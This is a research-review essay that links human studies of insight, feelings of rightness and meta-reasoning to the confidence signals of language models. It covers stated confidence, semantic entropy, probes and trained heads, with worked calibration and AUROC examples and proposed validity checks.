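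Later experiments support the doubt about sorting problems in advance but not the proposed remedy. In *How to Detect Insight Moments in Problem Solving Experiments*, Laukkonen and Tangen (2018) gave 80 students 20 verbal insight problems and collected warmth ratings and reports of whether each solution had come with an "Aha!" moment. The two measures correlated at only 0.08 across the roughly 180 correct solutions with enough ratings. Students reported an Aha! moment for 76 percent of the solutions that followed flat warmth and 51 percent of those that followed rising warmth. The two measures seem to agree somewhat more closely in these percentages than in the correlation, but about half of the apparently gradual solutions still felt like insights. Laukkonen and Tangen point out that a person can feel steady progress along a wrong path and then suddenly see the right one.

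Metcalfe and Wiebe used the triangle problem, which asks people to turn a triangle of ten circles upside down by moving three of them. In *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, Wiley and Miller (2026) gave it and three other puzzles to 377 students and asked for the first move each student considered. Of the 90 correct solutions to the triangle, 78 came from students whose first move was already right. The other 12 came from students who started with the wrong idea and changed it, which is what an insight problem is supposed to require. Wiley and Miller acknowledge that some students may have rethought the problem before they reported a move. Metcalfe and Wiebe, however, removed problems that students solved on sight, so their insight set probably contained fewer easy successes.

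In *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016) used the same set of problems to study both kinds of solution, instead of comparing different sets. They showed 51 students videos of 32 magic tricks and asked how each trick worked. People can solve the same trick through a sudden idea or step-by-step elimination, so the students reported after each solution whether it came with an Aha! moment. They reported one on 29 percent of the 971 trials analyzed.

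The experiment found no difference in how warmth ratings rose before insight solutions and before other solutions. This fails to reproduce the 1987 result, but the test was weak because students rated their warmth at most five times per trick, and only 50 insight solutions and 162 others had enough ratings to analyse. Students could also hand in answers they doubted, which would remove the rise in warmth if that rise came from people persuading themselves. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the earlier difference came from how people solved the problems or from the problems and instructions.

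### Answers that arrive with a feeling of insight

Even if people can't predict an insight, they might recognise a correct one when it comes. Solutions that feel like insights are right more often. In the magic-trick experiment, students were correct on 57 percent of the solutions that came with an Aha! moment and 37 percent of the others. *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions* (Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues, 2016) reports the same pattern in four experiments. In one kind of puzzle, people saw three words, such as crab, pine and sauce, and had to find a fourth that forms a compound with each (apple). According to Otto's account of the study for Drexel University, *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right*, 94 percent of insight answers to the verbal puzzles were correct, compared with 78 percent of answers worked out deliberately. For visual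 puzzles, the figures were 78 and 42 percent.

Part of this advantage may come from guessing. People had 15 or 16 seconds per puzzle, and 34 percent of the verbal answers they gave in the last five seconds were wrong, compared with 10 percent of earlier ones. Most of the late errors came from people who were reasoning deliberately. Salvi and colleagues suggest that deliberate solvers can guess from a partial result when time runs out, while people waiting for an insight have no answer to give until it arrives.

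The accuracy of insights also varies widely between tasks. In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, more than 400 people attempted three kinds of word-association puzzle. Insight answers were correct 63 percent of the time on two of them and 38 percent on the third, and were more accurate than deliberate answers on all three. Deliberate answers on one of the easier puzzles were also correct 38 percent of the time. People therefore can't judge how likely an answer is to be right from a feeling of insight alone, because they also need to know how hard the task is.

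Within a single task, the feeling separates right answers from wrong ones only weakly. The students in the magic-trick experiment reported an Aha! moment for 39 percent of correct solutions (160 of 414) and 22 percent of wrong ones (121 of 557). Used alone as a yes-or-no signal, these reports have an AUROC of about 0.58. In a similar experiment, Danek and Wiley had 70 students rate their Aha! experiences on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings averaged 66.5 for correct solutions and 52.3 for wrong ones, but 417 of the 1,124 wrong solutions were rated above 66.5. If about half of the 654 correct solutions were also rated above 66.5, most of the solutions with such high ratings were wrong.

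Psychologists call these confident errors false insights and can induce them deliberately. In one procedure, people first see words related in meaning to a target word, then an anagram that looks like a scrambled version of the target but spells something else. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, 150 people reported a false insight on 35 to 39 percent of these trials and on fewer than 10 percent of trials with other anagrams. The earlier words made a wrong answer come to mind easily, and people took that ease as a sign that they had solved the anagram. In *The illusion of insight* (2023), detailed warnings made false insights less frequent but did not prevent them.

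Answers to Wiley and Miller's first-move question fit the same explanation. Aha! ratings were highest when students' first move was already right. If an Aha! moment marked a change in how a person understood the problem, ratings should have been highest when students began with a wrong move and then found the solution. Wiley and Miller conclude that people infer the feeling from cues such as how easily a solution came and how pleasant it was to find, much as they infer a feeling of knowing. In Danek and Wiley's data, faster solutions also had higher Aha! ratings. Correct solutions were faster on average, at 36 seconds against 42 for incorrect ones, so speed was a valid cue overall, but it would have misled students whenever a wrong idea came quickly.

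A strong feeling of insight may also stop people from noticing their mistakes. In the study by Hedne and colleagues, students proposed a solution to a magic trick and then chose among four explanations. When their own solution was wrong, they reported picking the option closest to it 63 percent of the time if it had come as an insight and 51 percent of the time if it had not. *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty* describes another experiment, in which people compared their solutions with the correct ones. Those who insisted that a wrong solution was right had given it higher Aha! ratings, on average, than those who accepted the error.

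People may also judge their insights less accurately than their other solutions, but this is less certain. Hedne and colleagues measured how well each student's confidence separated correct from wrong answers, using a statistic equivalent to AUROC. It averaged 0.64 for ordinary solutions, clearly above chance, and 0.57 for insights, which was not clearly above chance. The researchers conclude that students seemed unable to tell right insights from wrong ones. But the difference between the two values was not significant in the 33 students who had both. Across the pooled insight trials, confidence was also higher for correct solutions (81 out of 100) than for wrong ones (74).

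### How confidence controls reasoning

Researchers in meta-reasoning, the monitoring and control of reasoning, study how people use such feelings as they work. People usually give a reasoning problem a quick intuitive answer, and Gangemi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Mancini (2014) note in *Feelings of error in reasoning* that a metacognitive experience accompanies it. For example, another of Metcalfe and Wiebe's insight problems asks when water lilies covered half of a lake, if they double in area every day and cover all of it after 60 days. Day 30 comes to mind at once, because 30 is half of 60, but the answer is day 59, one doubling before the end.

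Valerie Thompson uses the term "feeling of rightness" for the sense that a first answer is correct. In *Intuition, reason, and metacognition* (2011), Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook asked people to give the first answer that came to mind, rate how right it felt, and then reconsider for as long as they liked. When the first answer felt less right, people spent longer reconsidering and changed it more often. Faster answers felt more right, but the feeling was a poor predictor of whether they were correct. Someone who instantly thinks of a wrong answer may therefore never do the check that would expose the mistake.

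People who do keep working also have to decide when to stop. Rakefet Ackerman (2014), in *The diminishing criterion model for metacognitive regulation of time investment*, proposes that they work until their confidence reaches a target, and that this target falls as time passes. Someone might accept an answer after ten seconds only if they are 90 percent sure of it, but settle for 50 percent after two minutes. Ackerman found that people's confidence rose while they worked on a problem, but that they were less confident in the answers they had spent longest on. If the target were fixed, they should have been about equally confident in every answer. People were still less confident in their slower answers when they had the option to say "don't know", so many chose to submit an answer they doubted rather than abstain.

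Ackerman and Thompson (2017) combined these findings in *Meta-Reasoning*, a framework that extends Nelson and Narens's scheme of monitoring and control from memory to reasoning. A person first judges whether a problem is solvable and worth attempting. The first answer comes with a feeling of rightness, confidence changes as the person keeps working, and at the end they judge either their answer or their decision to give up. Each judgment is based on cues, such as how easily ideas come, and affects what the person does next. A cue may be more reliable at some points than at others. In the lily problem, an answer comes to mind easily, which could lead a person to feel correctly that the problem is solvable but wrongly that their first answer is right.

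The same cue may also work better for one kind of task than another. Wiley and Miller argue that a sense of ease is a fairly good guide when people judge their memory, but a worse one when they judge whether they understand a text, because they can find a passage easy to read and remember without understanding it.

Word triads like crab, pine and sauce allow a closer comparison, because people can either solve them or memorise them. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Insightful Solutions Are Really Incremental*, describes an experiment in which people reliably picked out the triads that had a solution, even when they could not find it. This is evidence against the idea that people get no warning at all before they solve an insight problem, though knowing that a solution exists is different from knowing that one will find it.

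Ackerman and Beller (2017), in *Shared and distinct cue utilization for metacognitive judgements during reasoning and memorisation*, mixed solvable word triads with random ones that had no solution. They measured how many associations each triad seemed to bring to mind, a cue much like accessibility in studies of memory. People appeared to use this cue both when solving the triads and when memorising them, since their judgments rose with it in both tasks. The cue reliably predicted how well they would remember a triad and whether a solution they had already produced was correct, but not whether a triad could be solved.

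## What the human findings predict about language models

The human findings apply to language models only if they rest on something people and models share. The best candidate is that confidence depends on cues, which should be true of any system that infers its chance of success. But cues can only reflect what exists at the moment of judgment, and that differs between recall and reasoning.

The botanist's birth year is either stored in the model or missing before anyone asks for it, and the familiarity of the name is some evidence of which. Fu and colleagues found that the signal behind a model's yes-or-no judgment of whether it could answer was strongest about two-thirds of the way through its layers, the successive stages of its computation. Earlier work had placed factual associations about a third of the way through. The judgment could therefore draw on a fact the model has begun to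 retrieve before writing anything, as well as on the question's wording.

A slip at step six of the word problem, by contrast, has not happened yet when the model finishes reading. The question may indicate how often the model slips on problems like it, but not whether it will slip this time. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this difference in *Reasoning Theater*, where they tried to read models' final answers from their internal activity partway through their reasoning. On exam questions that mostly require recall, they could do so with high accuracy from the start. On graduate-level science questions with several steps, their accuracy began near chance and rose gradually. But an early answer may change, and *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that being able to read an answer does not show when the model committed to it.

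### The argument in numbers

Suppose that every problem in a set takes ten steps and that the model gets each step right 97 percent of the time, independently of the others. It solves 74 percent of the problems (0.97^10 ≈ 0.737). If it gives 74 percent as its confidence before each problem, it is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is 0.5 because every problem gets the same number. A better monitor would not help, because the problems the model will fail do not yet differ from the ones it will solve.

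Now suppose that half the problems take 5 steps and half take 20. The model solves about 86 of 100 short problems and 54 of 100 long ones, leaving 14 and 46 errors. These results contain 8,400 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer belongs to the shorter problem in 3,956 pairs, and both problems have the same length in 3,688. If ties count as half, step count alone has an AUROC of 0.69. Anyone could get that score by counting steps, without access to the model. Among problems of the same length, the AUROC is still 0.5.

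A monitor can reach a higher AUROC on recall than on reasoning. Suppose a model has learned the answers to 100 trivia questions, of which it gets 95 right, and has not learned the answers to another 100, of which it gets 5 right by guessing. A monitor that perfectly separated the two sets would have an AUROC of 0.95. In both this example and the reasoning one, the monitor has the exact chance of success for every question. It does better on recall because those chances are 5 and 95 percent, which are closer to 0 and 100 than the 54 and 86 percent for the reasoning problems. A real monitor would fall short of 0.95 to the extent that its cues were misleading about which facts the model had learned.

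*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same step-error model and states its assumptions: each step has the same chance of success, steps are independent, and the language model never corrects a mistake. The chance of getting every step right then falls to one half after ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps, where p is the accuracy per step. That is about 23 steps at 97 percent, 69 at 99 percent and 693 at 99.9 percent. A stronger language model therefore has the same difficulty, but on longer problems.

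Real models break these assumptions. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes made later ones more likely, although models trained to reason at length before answering largely avoided this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the formula as only a baseline, because recovery and dependence between errors can put the success rate well above or below it. Neither recovery nor dependence by itself makes the outcome easier to predict from the question, but differences in difficulty between steps would. If a model almost always failed at long multiplication and almost never at addition, a monitor that detected the multiplication could rank problems well. The argument therefore predicts poor discrimination from the question alone only among problems whose difficulty the monitor cannot tell apart.

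### Could a good enough predictor foresee the error?

With its 97 percent figure, the example treats each step as a matter of chance, but developers can remove the chance by using greedy decoding, where the model always writes the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). The question and the model's weights then determine the slip at step six, so a good enough predictor could in principle forecast it.

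In practice, greedy decoding does not fully determine the outcome. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size (the number of requests a computer processes together). Across these combinations, one small reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can change the last digits. That tiny change can alter which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the derivations may diverge from there. But the variation nearly disappeared when Yuan and colleagues calculated with more digits, so it answers the objection only for systems as people usually run them.

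A better reply is that the predictor might have to do the computation itself. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what the standard architecture of language models can compute. Under common assumptions about numerical precision, a model that answers in a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which covers what circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can do. If the model can first write out enough intermediate steps, it can solve any problem solvable in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's length. Researchers believe that the second class is much larger. If so, a model can solve some problems in writing that it cannot solve in a single pass, and question-time confidence has to be computed in a single pass.

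This reply is plausible but unproved. Nobody has shown that the two classes differ, and the theory concerns the hardest cases as problems grow without limit. Predicting success can also be easier than solving the problem. If a model always forgot leap years, anyone could predict its failures on date problems by checking whether the interval included a February. For errors without such a marker, the surest method is to run the model and check its answer. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) points out that a model cannot run itself while it reads a question, so it has to estimate its own behaviour. An outside program can run the model, but that uses the computation that question-time confidence was supposed to save.

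A more practical objection is that the first few moves may settle most outcomes. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), probes predicted whether a model would succeed from its first few reasoning tokens, even with difficulty balanced. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that a wrong first step usually leads to a wrong final answer. These results look more like the triangle problem, where most people who succeeded had started with the right move, than like a chain of equal risks. In *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, Oh and Gobet (2025) propose, but have not tested, having models assess a task before they start on it, partly because models seldom recover from a poor start. These findings don't refute the argument about question-time confidence, because the first tokens are already part of an attempt. They do suggest that a developer might get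 a useful signal soon after the model starts, without running the whole derivation.

### Where models differ from people

A language model assigns a probability to every token it might write, and a developer can ask it the same question 50 times and count the answers. Neither is possible with a person's memory. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why such counts might be calibrated in base models, which have learned only to predict text. Suppose that when 70 percent of a model's answers to a question agree, the shared answer is right only 60 percent of the time. The model would predict its training text better if it made that answer less likely, so training should remove the error. But the model can make this adjustment only if it has some representation of that 70 percent agreement before it starts to write.

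A language model can probably predict its answer before it starts writing when asked for a capital city, but usually can't when it works through a hard mathematics problem in writing. As the theory predicts, base models were well calibrated on trivia, and even on mathematics when they had to answer at once, but poorly calibrated on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning. On easier problems they were underconfident, because the most common answer was nearly always right but many attempts missed it. The theory concerns calibration, so it does not guarantee that counting how many attempts gave each answer will separate right answers from wrong ones.

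A model can reread its written working after it answers, while a person who solves a problem mentally may forget how they got there. This should help the model judge whether its answer is right. However, Liu and colleagues cite evidence that long reasoning can make a model's self-assessment worse even as it improves the answers.

Language models are trained on many remarks about which subjects and puzzles people find hard. They can repeat these as judgments about themselves, which may be fairly accurate without any self-monitoring. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models given a record of their own past behaviour predicted their future behaviour less well than another model given the same record. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) likewise found that models were no better at predicting their own correctness than each other's. Steyvers and Peters mention a study that did find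 an advantage for self-prediction, so the question is still open. Similarly, in humans, group norms could predict a person's memory better than the person did.

Developers train many models on problems whose answers a program can check, and reward correct answers. A model gets far more of this feedback than any student, and might learn which kinds of problem it tends to fail. But it can earn the reward without representing its doubts. Nakkiran and colleagues see no reason to expect such training to produce calibration, and many of the models they tested after further training were overconfident. Liu and colleagues report better results when the reward also depends on how accurately a model judges itself.

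### From human cues to model signals

In *Heuristic Cues for Meta-Reasoning Judgments*, Ackerman (2019) reviews the cues that seem to affect people's confidence. Most have a possible counterpart in a model, but the two may work differently even when they have similar names.

| Cue in people | Possible counterpart in a model | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity of the question | How common its terms were in training, estimated from internal activity | After reading |
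| Beliefs about oneself and the task | Learned generalisations about what is difficult | After reading |
| Accessibility | How much relevant material a brief attempt produces | During an attempt |
| Fluency | Probability of the tokens written; length of the working | During an attempt |
| Number of answers considered | Number of different answers in the working | During an attempt |
| Self-consistency | Agreement among repeated answers | After several attempts |
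| Agreement with other people | Agreement with other models | After other models answer |

Of the human cues, fluency has the loosest match in language models. Psychologists usually measure it by response time, but a model typically spends about the same computation on an easy token as on a hard one, and the length of its written reasoning depends partly on how developers trained it. The cues also overlap, so a test on models should vary one cue while holding the others steady. According to Ackerman, the consistency of people's answers and the number of options they considered both predicted confidence in logic problems after researchers controlled for response time.

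### Predictions

If models infer confidence from cues like these, they should make errors similar to people's. A model that knows Darwin's birth year and the date of *On the Origin of Species* may be confident that it knows his age at publication before doing the subtraction, much as people who knew 25 + 39 tried to recall 25 × 39.

Models should also be overconfident when a familiar puzzle has a changed condition. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents, although most people say 10. If the puzzle is changed so that the bat costs $1.00, the ball does cost 10 cents, but a model that has seen the original many times may confidently answer 5. Fluency should also mislead. If a model miscopies a number in its second line and then calculates flawlessly, almost everything it has written will look right.

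| Situation and prediction | Policy failure | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar name, missing fact:** confidence is too high | The model answers when it should abstain or search | Confidence is no higher for missing facts about famous names than about obscure ones |
| **Consistent wrong answer:** agreement raises confidence regardless of truth | A rule that trusts agreement releases shared misconceptions | Confidence is clearly lower for wrong answers than for equally consistent right ones |
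| **Known facts, wrongly combined:** confidence follows the parts | The model answers at once instead of working the problem out or deferring | When the model knows all the parts, question-time confidence still separates right combinations from wrong ones |
| **Routine-looking problem with a twist:** confidence stays high as accuracy falls | The rule sends too few of these problems for checking | Confidence falls about as much as accuracy |
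| **Fluent but wrong derivation:** confidence follows fluency | The rule releases polished errors | Among equally fluent derivations, confidence is clearly lower for those with an invalid step |
| **Before and after solving:** post-answer confidence discriminates better on reasoning | Deferring before an attempt gives away solvable problems and keeps ones that will fail | Among problems of similar difficulty, question-time confidence discriminates as well as post-answer confidence |

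The gain from judging after an attempt depends on how well the model detects its mistakes. In the ten-step problems, question-time discrimination was 0.5. If the model rereads its work and flags half of the wrong derivations and none of the correct ones, the AUROC rises to 0.75. If it also flags a quarter of the correct ones, the AUROC is only about 0.63. More certain judgments are not necessarily more accurate. Fu and colleagues had a model judge whether it could solve mathematics problems after reading more and more of its own working, and its judgments moved closer to a firm yes or a firm no. They measured how well the earlier judgments predicted the final one, so their result doesn't show whether the final one was any more accurate.

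## Choosing a confidence signal and testing what it reads

Confidence signals differ in how much computation they need, how much access to the model they require, and whether they are available before the model answers. They can also give conflicting results for the same question, so a developer's choice of signal affects which answers an abstention or deferral rule lets through.

### How each signal works

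The simplest signal is stated confidence. The developer asks the model how sure it is, as a percentage or in words such as "almost certain", before or after it answers. This takes a few extra tokens and works with any model. Most deployed models do not provide their token probabilities, as Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) note in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, so stated confidence is often the only option that needs little compute.

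Where a developer can see token probabilities, getting them takes no computation beyond generating the answer. Multiplying them gives the probability of that exact wording, which can understate the model's confidence in the answer. If a model gives "Darwin" a probability of 0.5 and "Charles Darwin" 0.4, its total probability for that answer is 0.9.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an early study from the AI company Anthropic, avoided this problem by having the model judge its own answer. The model proposes an answer and is then shown that answer and asked whether it is true. The signal, called P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "true" as the next token. Getting it takes a second, short call to the model. *Generalized Correctness Models* uses a version with "yes" and compares it with stated confidence on multiple-choice exam questions. P(True) and stated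 confidence had almost the same AUROC for answers from Llama 3.1 8B (0.807 and 0.805), but P(True) did slightly worse for answers from Gemma 3 27B (0.707 against 0.738).

To measure answer consistency, a tester asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens, and checks how far the answers agree. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled several answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers. If ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one, the entropy is 0.80. It is 0 if all ten agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch confabulations, wrong answers that the model produces arbitrarily and that therefore tend to change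 between attempts. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the entropy is 0, as it is for a fact the model knows well.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) uses one call for an answer with stated confidence, one more for P(True), and three more for consistency. Three repeats are a bare minimum, since the share that match the original answer can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Repeats take little compute for the botanist's birth year, but each repeat of the ten-step word problem requires a whole new derivation.

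A probe needs access to the model's internal activity. The developer records that activity at a fixed point, such as the end of the question, for a large set of questions and marks which ones the model answered correctly. The developer then fits a simple classifier to predict correctness from the recorded activity. Once fitted, the probe takes almost no computation to use. A trained confidence head adds a similar classifier but also adjusts the model's own weights to make its success easier to predict.

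| Signal | What it requires | Extra cost per question | When it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A prompt | A few tokens | Before or after the answer |
| Token probability | Token probabilities | None | After the answer |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short call | After the answer |
| Answer consistency or semantic entropy | Several sampled answers | Several full answers | After several attempts |
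| Probe | Internal activity and marked answers | Almost none | After the question, or later |
| Trained confidence head | Model weights and marked answers | Usually one pass over the question | After the question, or later |

### Stated confidence under different prompts

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared stated confidence, probes and answer consistency on the same questions. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The recall questions came from SimpleQA, a set of difficult short-answer questions, and from PopQA, which they split into one set about popular subjects and one about obscure subjects. The reasoning problems were school arithmetic from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH, which were split into an easier and a harder set. Each of the six sets had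 500 questions.

Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a percentage, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. If these formats measured the same thing, they should rank the questions in a similar order. The researchers set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 in advance, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.13 between percentages and labels, 0.25 between labels and choices, and −0.07 between percentages and choices.

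One reason is that the models gave 90 percent or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, which leaves little variation for ranking the answers. Yet the models passed on 27 percent of those same questions when they had the choice. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero. With a probability p of being right, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is positive whenever p is above two-thirds. A model that was really 90 percent sure and tried to maximize its expected score would never have passed.

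The models were small, and larger ones may be more consistent. Changing the format may also alter how a model reports an estimate it has already formed. Kumaran and colleagues showed a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, trivia questions with its own answers and asked it to rate its confidence. Information about confidence was already present in the model's activity at the line break after the answer, before the model had processed the request for a rating. When they replaced that activity with activity from a question with a different rating, the new rating moved towards the other question's rating, although the original question and answer had not changed. Token probabilities explained only part of the ratings. The ratings were not especially accurate, with an AUROC of 0.71.

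### Splitting the Brier score

Ghosh and colleagues separated calibration from discrimination using a method that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. It starts from the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Sort N answers into groups with similar confidence. If group k has n_k answers, average confidence f_k and accuracy o_k, and overall accuracy is ō, then approximately

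Brier score = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The first term, reliability, measures calibration error. The second, resolution, measures how much accuracy differs between the groups, so a higher value is better. The third, uncertainty, depends only on how many answers are right.

The signal that gave 0.6 to each of 100 answers, 60 of them right, has a reliability term (calibration error) of 0 and a resolution of 0, so its Brier score of 0.24 is all uncertainty. The signal that gave 0.95 to the right answers and 0.85 to the wrong ones has a worse Brier score, 0.29. But its resolution is 0.24, the highest possible, and all of its Brier score is calibration error, which relabelling could remove.

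Ghosh and colleagues had all three signals for 842 test questions. The models answered 28 percent of those questions correctly, so uncertainty was about 0.202 for every signal.

| Signal | Expected calibration error | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (labels) | 0.037 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
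| Probe | 0.050 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Answer consistency | 0.070 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error and answer consistency the highest, but consistency had twice the resolution, removing about 32 percent of the uncertainty compared with 16 percent. Stated confidence looked well calibrated because, after adjustment, it stayed close to the models' average accuracy. The 842 questions came from ten combinations of model and question set. In nine of them, adjusted stated confidence never rose above 50 percent, so a rule that released only answers above that level would have released none.

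Ghosh and colleagues adjusted the signals separately for each combination and then pooled them, so some of each signal's resolution may come from differences between question sets. The same adjustment raised the correlation between stated confidence and the probes from 0.09 to 0.83, mostly because both then reflected how hard each set was. Consistency's advantage also required sampling ten answers per question.

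### How early a probe can predict agreement

Ghosh and colleagues also tested how deep in a model's layers a probe first became informative. For each question, they sampled ten answers and calculated their semantic entropy. They trained probes on the model's activity at the end of the prompt to predict whether a question would fall in the half whose answers disagreed more. They counted a probe as informative from the first depth at which its AUROC reached 0.65 and stayed at or above it at the next depth they tested.

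Probes that predict a model's consistency became informative at an average of 7 percent of the model's depth for recall and 28 percent for reasoning. Consistency is not correctness, since a model that always gives the same wrong date counts as consistent. The earlier signal for recall therefore does not show that a model detects what it knows sooner than it can assess a reasoning problem.

The early signal for recall may also come from the wording of the question. Ghosh and colleagues trained a classifier on weighted word counts from the prompt, with no access to the model. In 9 of the 11 recall cases, it did at least as well as the probe at the depth where the probe first became informative. For example, on popular subjects in PopQA with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the classifier's AUROC was 0.88 and the probe's was 0.86. Deeper in the network, the best probe beat the word-count classifier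 in all 11 cases, by 0.04 to 0.13, although choosing the best of 21 depths favours the probe. Later layers may therefore contain information that the words alone do not provide.

The gap between recall and reasoning also depends on the reasoning task. Probes became informative at 30 to 60 percent of model depth on school arithmetic, but at 5 to 15 percent on the harder MATH problems, much as they did for recall. Without school arithmetic, the average gap shrinks from 21 to 13 percentage points. The researchers' original test, which used five depths, gave only marginal support for a gap (p = 0.052), and they designed the finer test after seeing that result.

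### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Since measuring consistency takes a lot of computation and stated confidence is unreliable, a developer might train the model to predict its own success. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) did this with ten open-weight models, using multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without writing out any working, and a trained head estimated their accuracy before they answered. Yax and colleagues defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model gave to the correct option. They measured answer consistency as 1 − H / ln M, where H is the entropy of the probabilities across M options. This measure is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it puts everything on one option.

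Before training, the models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics that the training questions had not covered. The improvement held for every model and dataset. However, the first correlation uses stated confidence and the second uses confidence computed by a trained head, so training may not account for the whole difference.

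When trained confidence is plotted against accuracy for each medical question, the points for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, form a U, a weakness that the average correlation hides. If the model gives each of four options 25 percent, accuracy is 0.25 and consistency is 0. If it puts 97 percent on the correct option and 1 percent on each of the others, accuracy is 0.97 and consistency is about 0.88. If the 97 percent goes to a wrong option instead, accuracy falls to 0.01 but consistency is still about 0.88. Confidence that follows consistency will therefore be lowest near an accuracy of 0.25 and rise on both sides.

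The left side of the U contains the questions on which the model reliably chose a wrong answer, and its trained confidence on them was often far too high. Confidence never fell below 25 percent, although accuracy did on many questions. Across all the medical test questions, trained confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. This pattern resembles Koriat's finding that students' feelings of knowing were useful on ordinary questions and useless on those that drew mostly wrong answers.

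The pattern reversed on arithmetic, where trained confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Yax and colleagues suspected that this was because the test questions closely resembled the training questions, so they tested each model on every dataset. For models trained on arithmetic, confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. For models trained on science or medicine, it tracked consistency on every dataset. The further an individual question was in meaning from the nearest training questions, the more closely confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy.

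Yax and colleagues compare accuracy tracking to the knowledge of an outside observer who has seen the model fail at similar questions, and consistency tracking to reading one's own state, which is possible for any question. When they attached the head to the middle of the network instead of the end, it still tracked consistency but mostly stopped tracking accuracy. The head was therefore not simply copying the answer probabilities from the final layer.

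These results support the prediction that agreement raises confidence regardless of truth, but only for questions unlike those in training. A developer who trains and tests a head on similar questions could see excellent results, then find that the head misses confident errors on new kinds of questions. The models had mostly 3 to 9 billion parameters and answered without reasoning, so the experiment does not show what a trained head would learn from long derivations.

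### Five checks on a confidence signal

A high AUROC does not show why a signal works, and the reason determines when it will stop working. The simplest check is to train a classifier to predict correctness from the text of the question, then see how much adding the signal improves it. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe using 24,576 internal values predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.683 before the model had stated an answer. A baseline using token probabilities and six features of the question reached 0.681. Adding the internal values to that baseline raised its AUROC by about 0.05, but the study treats this gain as unresolved.

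Differences between datasets can mislead in the same way. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes that told three kinds of reasoning apart with perfect accuracy. When they removed information about the source dataset, the number of options and response length, accuracy fell to chance. The original probes could therefore have succeeded by recognising the dataset. The result cannot rule out distinct representations for the kinds of reasoning, because each kind came from a single dataset and removing the dataset information also removed the label. A comparison between trivia and mathematics problems has the same difficulty.

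A developer can also check whether a different model predicts success equally well. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B were about equally good at predicting either model's correctness from the questions alone. When they were also given the answers, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, probably because Qwen could produce more of the right answers. If an outside model does as well as the model itself, the developer can use the outside model with systems whose internal activity is inaccessible.

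The developer should also hold difficulty constant. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) measures difficulty as the share of a reference group of models that fail a problem, much as Nelson and colleagues used the share of other people who failed to recall an answer. A signal that only separates hard problems from easy ones will lose its advantage among problems with the same score. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), stated confidence kept an average AUROC of 0.74 with difficulty held constant, across nine benchmarks and four models. A method that also used the outcomes of the model's past attempts reached 0.79. Stated confidence can therefore reflect more than difficulty, despite the poor results in the Ghosh audit.

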